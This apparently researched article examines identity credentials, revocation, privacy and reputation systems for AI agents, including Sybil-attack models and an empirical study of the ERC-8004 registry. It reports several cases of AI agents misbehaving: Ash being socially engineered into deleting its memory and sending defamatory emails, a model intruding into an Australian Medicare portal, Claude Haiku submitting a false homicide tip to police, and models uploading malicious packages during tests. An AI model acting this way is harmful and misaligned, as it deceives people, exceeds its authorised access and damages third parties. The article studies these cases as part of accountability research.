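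Signatures would not have exposed this attack, because Ash itself was sending the messages, and its signatures would have been valid even though it was following the wrong instructions. Baxi's rule that a change to the model's weights cancels the certificate wouldn't have helped either, as the weights never changed. An issuer could include a hash of the instruction files in the credential, but this would miss edits to a document that the files only link to. An agent that updates its memory every day would also need a new credential every day.

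Signatures would also have helped in another of the cases, where a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. In the shared channel, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused to obey. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. Another researcher later used the same trick to make Ash email defamatory claims about a named person to all its contacts. If the software around Ash had required the owner's signature for such commands, copying a display name would not have worked. The check has to be in that software rather than in the model, because Ash caught the impersonation in one channel and missed it in another.

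Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are. They also let untrusted people into the agents' channels, against OpenClaw's advice, but an agent in an open market can't follow that advice and still trade with strangers.

### Why no widely trusted issuer exists

Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for credentials are mature, but that no issuer is trusted enough to make agent credentials meaningful. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for anyone else's. People who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. Identity companies have started to sell agent credentials to businesses, but their systems work together only to a limited extent.

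Reid and colleagues compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt, a free automated issuer of certificates, filled for secure websites. Software can check who controls a web address, but checking the identity of a person or company usually requires documents. An issuer for agents would need staff or paid data sources in many countries, and might be liable for its mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise one. As of August 2026, no standards body had taken on the job, although NIST, the American standards agency, had named agent identity as a priority in February.

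An unreliable issuer can also be worse than none. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't make the checks it claimed to. One study they cite found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. An agent issuer that earns its fees from the operators it checks would be similarly tempted to approve everyone. The translator therefore has to decide which issuers to trust, and the bookshop's valid credential is of no use if its issuer isn't on the translator's list.

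### Revocation and short-lived credentials

Suppose someone steals the shop's private key. The shop immediately removes the public key from its directory, but the translator's server keeps using its stored copy until that copy expires, which takes up to a day in the Web Bot Auth draft's example. The shop has no way to warn sites that hold copies, and Meunier and Major state that the protocol defines no revocation. A site that can't reach the directory also keeps the keys it already holds, because otherwise a short outage would cut off all of an operator's agents at once.

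Similarly, an issuer that cancels a credential has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it, unless a central provider answers every query about whether it is still good. Delegation makes cancellation harder. If the shop cancels its main agent's authority, the proofreading agent may still hold a token that works offline, and may have passed a narrower one to somebody else. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem. Services can agree to send one another cancellation notices, but those reach only the services that take part.

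*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that cancels a single link in the network of delegations rather than shutting down the whole agent. Suppose a café has authorised the same proofreading agent as the shop. If the shop cancels, the agent stays available as long as at least one independent chain of authority, such as the café's, still leads to it.

The usual way round slow revocation is to issue credentials that soon expire. This suits a person who logs in for an hour's work, but Reid and colleagues warn that it works badly for agents that run for a long time. The trade-off looks like this for an agent that runs all year and could make one payment per second:

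| Credential lasts | Renewals per year | Payments possible before it expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 525,600 | 60 |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 3,600 |
| 1 day | 365 | 86,400 |
| 90 days | About 4 | 7,776,000 |

An agent whose credential lasts one hour has to renew it with the issuer 8,760 times a year, and may lose its authority in the middle of a negotiation if the issuer is down. Someone who steals the credential still has time to make thousands of payments before it expires. Automatic renewal makes this worse, because an intruder who controls the agent's machine can renew the credential too. If the owner has to approve each renewal, they will probably soon approve them without looking.

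*Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, as well as how long it lasts. A credential good for five payments of up to $100 would cap the loss at $500, even if sellers are slow to learn that it has been cancelled. But the sellers need to share a count of the payments. If ten sellers each keep their own count, each will accept five payments, and the cap becomes $5,000.

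### When laboratories' agents reached other people's sites

In several incidents in 2026, site owners learned whose agent had visited them only when the AI company told them, months later. An OpenAI model that was researching Australian healthcare costs got into the government's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on press reports, OpenAI noticed in mid-August and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The government and OpenAI say there is no evidence that the model accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese alleged that the model wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation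 in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it.

The other well-documented case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police. Viviani's *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model posed as someone with information about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says Anthropic gave notice on 7 October, 81 days later.

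A signed identifier would probably have made the biggest difference in Philadelphia. The tip supposedly came from a witness, but a signed request would have carried the address of an Anthropic key directory. A site that checked signatures could have set the tip aside that day and written to Anthropic. However, the signature would have tied Anthropic to the wording of the tip only if it covered the contents of the form.

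A signature would have changed less in Australia. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal was built to give statistics to anonymous visitors. There was no reason for it to require a signature, and a valid one would not have closed the flaw that let the model run instructions on the server. It would have put OpenAI's name in the portal's logs, but somebody at the agency would still have had to notice the intrusion and check them. Nearly two months of the 84-day delay passed before OpenAI itself noticed. OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the government because it wanted to finish its investigation first, and an identifier would not have shortened that. After the email arrived, the agency took 12 days to contact OpenAI for details.

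Some agents also reach the internet when their operators believe they can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Engineers have little reason to give a web identity to an agent they believe is offline. To cover such cases, a laboratory would have to sign all traffic leaving its network, whatever the test's settings. Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records, which the affected companies could not have done.

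### Privacy and proof of personhood

The link that lets the bookshop find a cheat would also let others track honest people. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a political group and a job site, anyone who combines their records gets a detailed profile of its owner. Chan and colleagues also worry about whistleblowers and people at risk of harassment, and note that attackers could use agent IDs to find valuable targets. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

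Web Bot Auth is designed to identify the service rather than the person. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to an individual and prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. This works for Muse, whose users could all share Meta's identifier. But someone who runs OpenClaw at home on a personal domain is the only user behind the key, so the key in effect identifies that person.

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact about its owner without revealing the rest. In a simple version, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove only that it is a registered company, the bookshop reveals that fact and its random number. The translator recomputes the hash and finds it on the signed list, but can't read the other entries. Two sellers who compared their records would still see the same list and know they had the same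 customer. Zero-knowledge proofs can prevent this by proving that the holder has a valid credential without revealing the credential or anything else. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes them as promising but hard to combine with existing login standards and regulations.

If the translator knows only that some registered company placed the order, it can't sue when the payment fails. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when needed, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They leave open who could ask for the name and on what grounds. Those rules matter most to people with the strongest reasons for anonymity, such as a whistleblower who may fear the authorities that could demand the name.

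Proof of personhood addresses Sybil attacks more than accountability. Each person gets at most one root credential, and the credentials of all their agents derive from it. A site like Moltbook could then count people as well as agents, and a reputation system could treat a hundred endorsements from one owner as one. The owner's name can stay secret. But somebody has to ensure nobody enrols twice, and Reid and colleagues note that the usual tests, such as state documents, phone numbers and credit cards, are hard to scale. A person could also sell or lend the credential to a fraudster.

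Biometrics could make it harder for users to lend their credentials to someone else. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes a token that mixes a fresh biometric sample from the user with the agent's identifier and the scope of its task. A service can recover the agent's details only if the same person passes another biometric check. However, every user would first have to enrol with an identity provider, which people who object to being tracked may not want to do. Stolen biometric data is also harder to recover from than a stolen key, which the bookshop can replace in minutes, because its owner can't change their face or fingerprints.

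## Can reputation discipline an agent that can change its name?

The bookshop can use the translator's wallet address to look up what earlier customers wrote about it, even if nobody knows who owns the wallet. That makes reputation attractive in a market with no widely trusted issuer of identities. But the translator's owner can open a new wallet in seconds, so a bad review may hurt only until the owner switches.

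*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as both information and a sanction. If the translator did 490 of its last 500 jobs well, the bookshop can put the risk of a bad job at about 2%. The sanction is the business a seller loses when its rating falls. A low rating may put passengers off an Uber driver, for example, and the company can remove drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold. The sanction can fail even when the information is accurate, because an owner who plans to quit next week may have an excellent record but no future business to lose.

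The sanction also depends on how many people check. Nowak and Sigmund, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that strangers keep doing one another favours only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation exceeds the cost of a favour divided by its benefit. If a favour costs $20 to do and is worth $80 to the recipient, people need to know the other's reputation more than a quarter of the time.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

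Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how free name changes affect cooperation. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up the history of every name.

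If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everybody honest: cooperate with newcomers and with players who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. The rule fails when players can change names freely. A player can then cheat, collect the extra point and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone treats well, which economists call whitewashing.

Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter cheating if nobody made mistakes, but a single mistake would end all cooperation. A sturdier arrangement in this model is to let veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept this as their dues.

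Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. A veteran who cheats gains 1 point now but has to play the next round as a newcomer. If veterans cheat newcomers 58% of the time, being a newcomer lowers a player's score by about 1.1 points. The cheater has a 90% chance of still being in the game by then, so the expected loss is about 1 point, which cancels the gain.

Veterans cheat honest newcomers too, and each time this happens, the pair earns 1 point between them instead of 2. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff drops from 1 point to about 0.95. If a quarter leave, it drops to 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can freely change their names, however good the rating system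 is.

In an agent market, a new translator might accept worse terms at first, such as charging $60 instead of $80, delivering before the customer pays, or taking only small jobs. Friedman and Resnick's analysis favours the discount, because the buyer gains what the newcomer gives up, whereas nobody gains if a newcomer has to turn down large jobs that it would have done well.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it is hard to set one fee that suits both rich and poor players. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. The fee has to be over 100 points to deter the wealthy from cheating and paying again. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in a lifetime of cooperation, so it stays out. A bond that only cheaters forfeit would be fairer, but somebody then has to decide who cheated. Friedman and Resnick saw this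 as a drawback on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities.

They preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person one name per market and signs it without seeing it, so even the intermediary can't tell which name belongs to whom. Players who choose such a name can't whitewash a bad record by changing names, and newcomers who hold one no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. This is an early form of proof of personhood.

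### Fake customers

A whitewasher needs only one name at a time. An owner who runs many names at once can also use them to write good reviews for one another. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, shows why a market without a central identity authority can't reliably prevent this. Such a market can set newcomers a task that one participant couldn't do twice, or it can let established members vouch for them. Both methods have loopholes:

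- Suppose each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power can pass as a thousand newcomers.
- If the market tests newcomers one after another, a single laptop is enough for any number of fakes, because it is free again after each puzzle.
- If 20 endorsements admit a newcomer, 20 members who work together can admit as many fakes as they like.
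- Even an attacker with one laptop and no accomplices can exploit endorsements if members run their tests at different times. In a market with 10,000 honest members, it can show a different name to each group of 20 and end up with 500 accepted names.

Closing all these loopholes would require participants to have nearly equal resources and to all test every newcomer at the same moment. The system would also have to require more endorsements than there are dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network. He adds that some systems that seem to have no authority rely on a hidden one. For instance, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates them.

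A market could instead accept that fakes exist and look for a Sybil-proof score, meaning one that fakes can't raise. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score can be Sybil-proof if it is both global and symmetric. A global score is the same for every viewer, and a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. An attacker can therefore build a copy of the whole market out of fakes, including the most respected seller and all its satisfied customers. The copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the fake seller gets the same score as the real one.

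The result does not rule out scores that start from a particular viewer. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls personalised reputation a necessary condition for a Sybil-proof system. One method scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from the viewer through parties that have worked together, with each link limited to the value of that past work. If the bookshop's only link to a cluster of fakes is one $50 job that the attacker did properly, no fake can score above 50 for the bookshop, even if the fakes have written thousands of reviews about one another.

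The attacker can still have a hundred fakes that score 50 each. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) therefore add up the scores of all the fakes and compare the total with what the attacker earned by honest work. The water-pipe method fails this stricter test. They set out conditions under which a score would pass, but warn that making a score resistant to fakes often means rewarding honest contributions less. A personalised score would also be of little use to a bookshop that has bought very little, since few pipes lead out from the shop.

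Personalised scores would at least be easy to retrofit. The ERC-8004 registry standard lets customers publish ratings but doesn't prescribe a formula for combining them, so each marketplace or buyer can choose its own.

### When cheating beats honesty

Even if every review were genuine, an owner with a good reputation might do better by cashing it in. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice. In each period, an agent either works honestly or steals part of what customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new name. Cheating beats honesty in the current period if

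[*θ* − *f* − *κS*(1 − *a*)]*v* − *κR* > 0

Suppose a purchasing agent orders stock for small shops, using their money, and keeps a 5% commission. The symbols then mean:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Money that customers entrust to the agent in one period | Varies |
| *θ* | Share of that money the agent could steal | 0.6 |
| *f* | Share it earns as a fee for honest work | 0.05 |
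| *κS* | Stake it forfeits if it cheats, as a share of *v* | 0 at first |
| *a* | Cost per period of keeping one dollar locked up as a stake | 0.02 |
| *κR* | Fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating | $500 |

An agent that cheats takes *θv*, loses its stake of *κSv* and pays *κR* to start again. An honest agent earns *fv*, but it can't use its stake for anything else, which costs it *aκSv*. The formula subtracts the honest agent's total from the cheating agent's. It leaves out the cost of doing good work, which only the honest agent bears, so cheating can be more profitable than honesty even slightly below the threshold.

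Without a stake, the condition becomes 0.55*v* > $500, so cheating earns more than honesty in the period once *v* exceeds about $909. A new agent with $500 of orders would make $25 honestly but lose $200 by cheating, because the $300 it could steal wouldn't cover the $500 cost of starting again. With $10,000 of orders, an agent would make $500 honestly and $5,500 by cheating. A better reputation attracts more orders, so it also increases the gain from cheating.

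A stake narrows the gap. These are the results at *v* = $10,000:

| Stake | Amount locked up | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from honesty | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5,500 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 0.50 | $5,000 | $500 | $400 | $100 |
| 0.55 | $5,500 | $0 | $390 | −$390 |

A stake of half the volume still leaves a $100 gain from cheating. The gain disappears at about 51%, so a stake of 55% is enough to remove it. At 55%, the honest agent has to lock up $5,500 and gives up $110 in each period, more than a fifth of its commission. A small operator may not have $5,500 to spare, which is also Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees.

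The 0.55 stake also stops deterring cheating once the agent's orders exceed about $45,000 per period, because the amount it could steal grows with its orders while the cost of starting again stays at $500. The stake would have to be at least 0.56 to remove the gain from cheating at every volume.

These figures assume that a cheat always forfeits its stake. If the evaluator catches only half of all thefts, the break-even stake at $10,000 rises from 0.51 to 1.04, so the agent would have to lock up more money than its customers entrust to it. Escrow may be cheaper where someone can check the work before the agent is paid, because it reduces the share the agent can steal. If escrow cut *θ* from 0.6 to 0.1, cheating would be unprofitable on orders up to $10,000, even with no stake.

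### Adding future income

The decision also depends on future income. An honest agent keeps its reputation and can earn fees again next period, while one that cheats has to rebuild. Gatta and colleagues discount this income by a factor *β* between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.95 means that a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today, which suits an owner who thinks the business has a 5% chance of ending each period anyway.

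The calculation is simplest when reputations change very slowly. An honest agent then earns about the same fee in every period, and the whole stream is worth *fv*/(1 − *β*) today. Suppose there is no stake, and a cheat pays the $500 to start again but gets almost no orders under its new name. The totals are:

| Orders per period | Cheat now | Stay honest, *β* = 0.95 | Stay honest, *β* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
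| $2,000 | $700 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,500 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $11,500 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

With *β* = 0.95, honesty is more profitable at every volume, and its advantage grows with reputation. With *β* = 0.90, cheating is more profitable above $5,000, and a larger reputation makes honesty less attractive. Gatta and colleagues found that, in general, the temptation for agents without a stake grows with reputation if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*) and shrinks if it is smaller. Here *θ* is what an agent can steal from each dollar of orders, and *f*/(1 − *β*) is all the fees it could ever earn by keeping that dollar of orders coming.

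Future income also makes smaller stakes effective. In the case with *β* = 0.90 and $10,000 of orders, a stake of 0.07 makes honesty the more profitable choice, and it costs the agent $14 per period instead of $110. But an owner who is about to leave for good has no future fees to lose and doesn't have to pay to start again, so deterring that owner takes the full stake of 0.56.

The other crucial assumption is that an agent earns almost nothing under a new name. Suppose instead that a cheat can rebuild its old volume after some periods without income. At *β* = 0.95 and $10,000 of orders, cheating is more profitable than honest trading if rebuilding takes 14 periods or fewer. If a period is a month, a cheat that can build a convincing record within a year would earn more by cheating repeatedly under new names.

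Software may be able to do that much faster. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent makes many small, honest trades in a few hours and then uses the record it has built to commit one big theft. Newcomers' dues therefore have to cost money or take time. A rule that a new seller must complete 100 jobs would hardly slow an agent that can do 100 tiny jobs in a morning, especially if it can hire itself under other names.

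### Stakes can backfire

Gatta and colleagues also compared an agent that has to take a new name after cheating with one that keeps its name but gets a worse rating. When they solved the model numerically, forcing a new name generally left fewer situations in which cheating was the best choice. An agent that keeps its name keeps its record, and one bad rating does little damage to a long record. A registry that averages all ratings could therefore be too lenient with an established seller that steals once. Erasing a seller's whole record after a proven theft would deter more cheating, but it would also make false accusations more damaging.

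Raising the stake usually reduced the number of situations in which cheating paid. In one set of simulations, Gatta and colleagues raised it in steps from zero to 30% of volume, and cheating eventually stopped paying at any level of reputation. But a stake also makes honest work less profitable. If *a* is greater than 1 − *β*, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as *a* is smaller than the fee rate *f*. The paper leaves open what happens when the cost of the stake exceeds the whole fee. In the example, the cost would exceed the fee at a stake of 0.55 if locking up a dollar cost 10 cents per period instead of 2.

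Stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. In a version of the model where no agent cheats, a larger stake never increases agents' effort and can reduce it, because the extra orders that good work attracts become less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on stakes, or accepting assets that the owner has little other use for, since both lower *a*.

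These results are all theoretical and use parameters that Gatta and colleagues chose for illustration. Nobody has yet estimated *θ* or *β* for real agents. The model also leaves out fake reviews, so the real temptation may be greater.

### What does a rating describe if the agent has changed?

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent as a single decision-maker that weighs its future. Hu and colleagues argue that AI agents lack the continuity that reputation depends on. An owner who replaces an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory keeps the same key and reviews.

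Suppose the translator earned 500 good reviews with an expensive model and then switched to a cheap one. The reviews would no longer describe the service customers get. The model can also change without the owner intending it, because companies that rent out models can update them without notice. Outsiders can change an agent too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%.

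They also doubt that an agent can learn from a bad rating. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a complaint doesn't alter them. The software can save a note about the complaint, but the owner can delete it. In one of their thought experiments, someone adds to an agent's instructions that it has been to a "virtual jail". The agent may produce a convincing apology, but it behaves as before once that text is removed.

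The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility when one personality commits an offense that another may not remember. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they don't share one body.

They conclude that ratings for agents can fail and can also do harm, since users may trust a highly rated agent with more important tasks than they otherwise would, and regulators may think the problem is under control. They would rather set limits in advance on what agents can do, watch them as they work and stop them automatically when they break the rules.

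Parts of this argument go too far. Hu and colleagues write that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman's proof covers only symmetric ones. A rating can also be useful even if the seller changes somewhat. Diners still learn something from last month's reviews of a restaurant that has since changed cooks. How informative an agent's rating is depends on how often the agent's parts change and how much each change matters, and this has to be measured.

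### Rating the principal instead

The obvious reply is that customers should rate and punish the agent's owner, who chose the cheap model and loses money when customers leave. Gatta and colleagues' formula works just as well with the owner as the decision-maker, whether or not the software can feel regret.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs. Most of them look much easier to meet for a principal:

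| Condition | Why an agent may fail it | Would a known principal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The name stays while the parts change | Yes, while the firm exists |
| Past conduct predicts future conduct | A new model or new instructions change behaviour | Partly |
| Repeated dealings | A different agent may turn up next time | Yes |
| Memory | The owner or an attacker can alter it | Yes |
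| Conduct that others can observe | The agent may behave well only in tests | Partly |
| Sanctions that hurt | A bad rating doesn't change the model | Yes, through lost income |
| Costly new identities | Anyone can copy an agent in seconds | Only if someone checks who the owner is |
| Others learn from the punishment | Each agent works from its own instructions and memory | Yes |

If customers know the principal only by a wallet address, the principal can whitewash as easily as the agent, so rating the principal depends on the identity binding that the open market still lacks. Even a registered company offers limited protection if its owner can set up another one cheaply.

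The reply also leaves part of the prediction problem unsolved, because an honest firm with a good reputation can still install a bad update. Hu and colleagues suggest configuration binding, which uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. But daily memory updates would keep erasing the record, just as they would keep cancelling a credential, and an owner might delay a security fix to keep a good score. Hu and colleagues say they haven't settled how large a change must be to count. A milder version would keep the principal's record but label each review with the version of the agent that did the work. The bookshop could then give less weight to reviews of older versions.

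Hu and colleagues object that the principal may be hard to hold responsible, and harder as agents become more independent. They describe three levels. At the first, a service has an identifiable operator, and Hu and colleagues accept that punishing the operator works. At the second, a task passes through a long chain of agents, and the person at the top may take the blame for conduct they neither understood nor controlled. At the third, nobody is left to punish, for example because the owner has abandoned an agent that is still running. They cite blockchain agents that control their own wallets as early examples, and expect the market to move towards the second and third levels.

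Most shopping agents in use today are at the first level, since companies such as Meta, xAI and OpenAI run them. The second level is a stronger objection for agents that hire other agents. If the bookshop's translator passes the work to a cheaper agent that botches it, the bookshop will blame the translator. This gives the translator a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully, as it does for a human contractor. Blaming the translator works less well if the damage falls on a stranger who never dealt with it and can't see who hired whom.

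The third level needs something other than ratings. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, so the agent would always have an owner and some assets behind it. This would help with agents whose creators register them, but not with agents that people have already abandoned.

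A stake would still have some effect on an abandoned agent. The threat of losing money may not deter it, but if it keeps cheating and forfeiting its deposits, it will eventually have nothing left to stake. Sellers and marketplaces that require a deposit would then turn it away, even though nobody knows who started it.

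## What happened when an open registry of agents was put into use?

ERC-8004 shows how a reputation system works in practice when anyone can join under any number of names. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025. Two of its three registries opened on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base, which have lower fees, about four days later. By mid-May the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 reviews, but few agents advertised a service, and most reviews came from wallets that may belong to coordinated groups.

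### How the registries work

The bookshop's translator would use the registries like this:

1. The translator's owner sends a transaction to the Identity Registry, which creates a token with the next free number. Whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry.
2. The owner adds a link to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses.
3. After a job, the bookshop's wallet sends the Reputation Registry a number, such as 95, with up to two tags for what the number measures. It can also link to a longer report.
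4. The next customer picks which reviewers to count, and the contract returns the average of their ratings.
5. For a valuable job, the owner can use the Validation Registry to ask a named validator to check the work.

| Registry | Who may write | On the blockchain | Off the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone may register an agent; its owner or appointed operators may update it | Number, owner, payout wallet, link to the file | Registration file |
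| Reputation | Any wallet except the agent's owner and operators | Reviewer's wallet, rating, tags, any withdrawal | Optional report, which may cite a payment |
| Validation | The owner or an operator asks; only the named validator answers | Validator, result from 0 to 100, hash of the request | The work and the evidence |

Only the original reviewer can withdraw a rating, and the withdrawn rating stays visible. The blockchain can also keep a hash of the reviewer's report, so readers can tell whether someone has altered the report. But Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) warns that a report on an ordinary web server may disappear.

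The designers loosened the rules for reviewers before launch. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required customers to register too, and a seller had to authorise each one to leave a review. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site dropped registration for customers but kept the authorisation, and limited ratings to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither the authorisation nor the limit. Requiring authorisation would have let a seller block customers who might complain, but it would also have prevented a rival from flooding the seller with bad ratings. A seller can review itself through a second wallet with or without that requirement.

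An owner can also sell an agent's token, and the ratings go with it, so a cheat can buy a good record instead of building one under a new name. Singh therefore advises customers to check for changes of ownership before they trust an agent's history.

### How many registrations led to a working agent?

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on the three networks up to 13 May 2026. They left out the Validation Registry because nobody had deployed it on a main network.

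They counted a registration as functional if its file was retrievable at the end of that period, carried the standard's exact type identifier and listed at least one service. They call these services "live" in their abstract but report no test of whether any of them answered. The definition may also exclude working agents, since a quarter of Base's registrations had a readable file that lacked the exact type identifier.

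| Result | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

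On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% had a valid file, but more than 49,000 registrations, nearly all on that network, used the same stock description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". The top 1% of wallets on BNB Smart Chain hold only 12% of the agents, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum, but this may not mean that ownership is more widely spread. Given the shared text, the wallets could belong to the users of one app, or to one owner with thousands of wallets.

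Some empty entries may be legitimate, because some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them out later. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses. Even so, the number of registrations is a very poor guide to how many agents are available for use.

Later counts suggest the same. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June had no customer reviews. Readers replied that agents may build trust through dealings that aren't recorded on the blockchain. ASPERN, a service that tracks agent-run investment funds, had counted 941,317 registrations by October, of which 22% had a readable file. It also contacted 2,579 of the servers behind agents, and 683 answered. This suggests that many declared services no longer run, but it doesn't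 measure the share of agents that work, because one server can host many agents.

### Who counts as a Sybil?

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by looking at where their wallets got their first money. A new wallet needs some of the network's own currency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain shows who sent it. The researchers worked as follows:

1. They found the first sender of funds to each reviewer's wallet.
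2. If another wallet had funded that sender, they traced the chain back to its start.
3. They grouped reviewers whose chains began at the same wallet, and merged groups when the same funder appeared on more than one network.
4. They left out funding that came from smart contracts, because a contract may serve many unrelated people.

The flagged percentages therefore measure shared funding, which is only indirect evidence of fraud. Exchanges usually pay out from ordinary wallets, so two strangers who bought their first coins on the same exchange could end up in one group. An app that covers its users' fees could link them too. Xiong and colleagues don't give an error rate for the label.

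Some of the groups behave much like a single operator. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all reviews on that network. Nearly three in four of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then became inactive. The label probably missed this group because it ignores funding from contracts, so it can undercount as well.

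Reviews that cite a payment are harder to interpret. Base had 770 of them, and 713 came from flagged reviewers. The researchers found the cited payment on the blockchain for 669 of the 770, so at least 612 of the flagged reviews cite a real payment. Either owners paid their own agents to make the reviews look real, or some flagged reviewers were genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder. The researchers couldn't generally tell which agent received the money, because nearly all of these payments went into one shared escrow contract.

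The label's uncertainty matters most for the last row of the table, because an agent counts as having no other reviews only if all its reviewers were flagged. The abstract also gives different figures for that row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%), so the row is uncertain by a few points even if the label is right. Still, the label would have to be wrong very often for most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain or Base to have a solid record. About 11,800 of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, so reviewers were scoring entries with no published way to hire the agent.

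Flagged reviews didn't always help the agents they rated. Xiong and colleagues took agents that had both flagged and other reviews and recalculated their scores without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by almost 16 for agents that advertised a service, as one would expect from paid promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered it by 9 points. Automatic scoring may explain some of the activity there better than promotion of particular agents.

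### The price of 1,000 false ratings

A reviewer pays only the network's transaction fee. At the median fees that Xiong and colleagues measured, 1,000 false ratings would cost:

| Network | One rating | 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | $55.00 |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | $4.20 |
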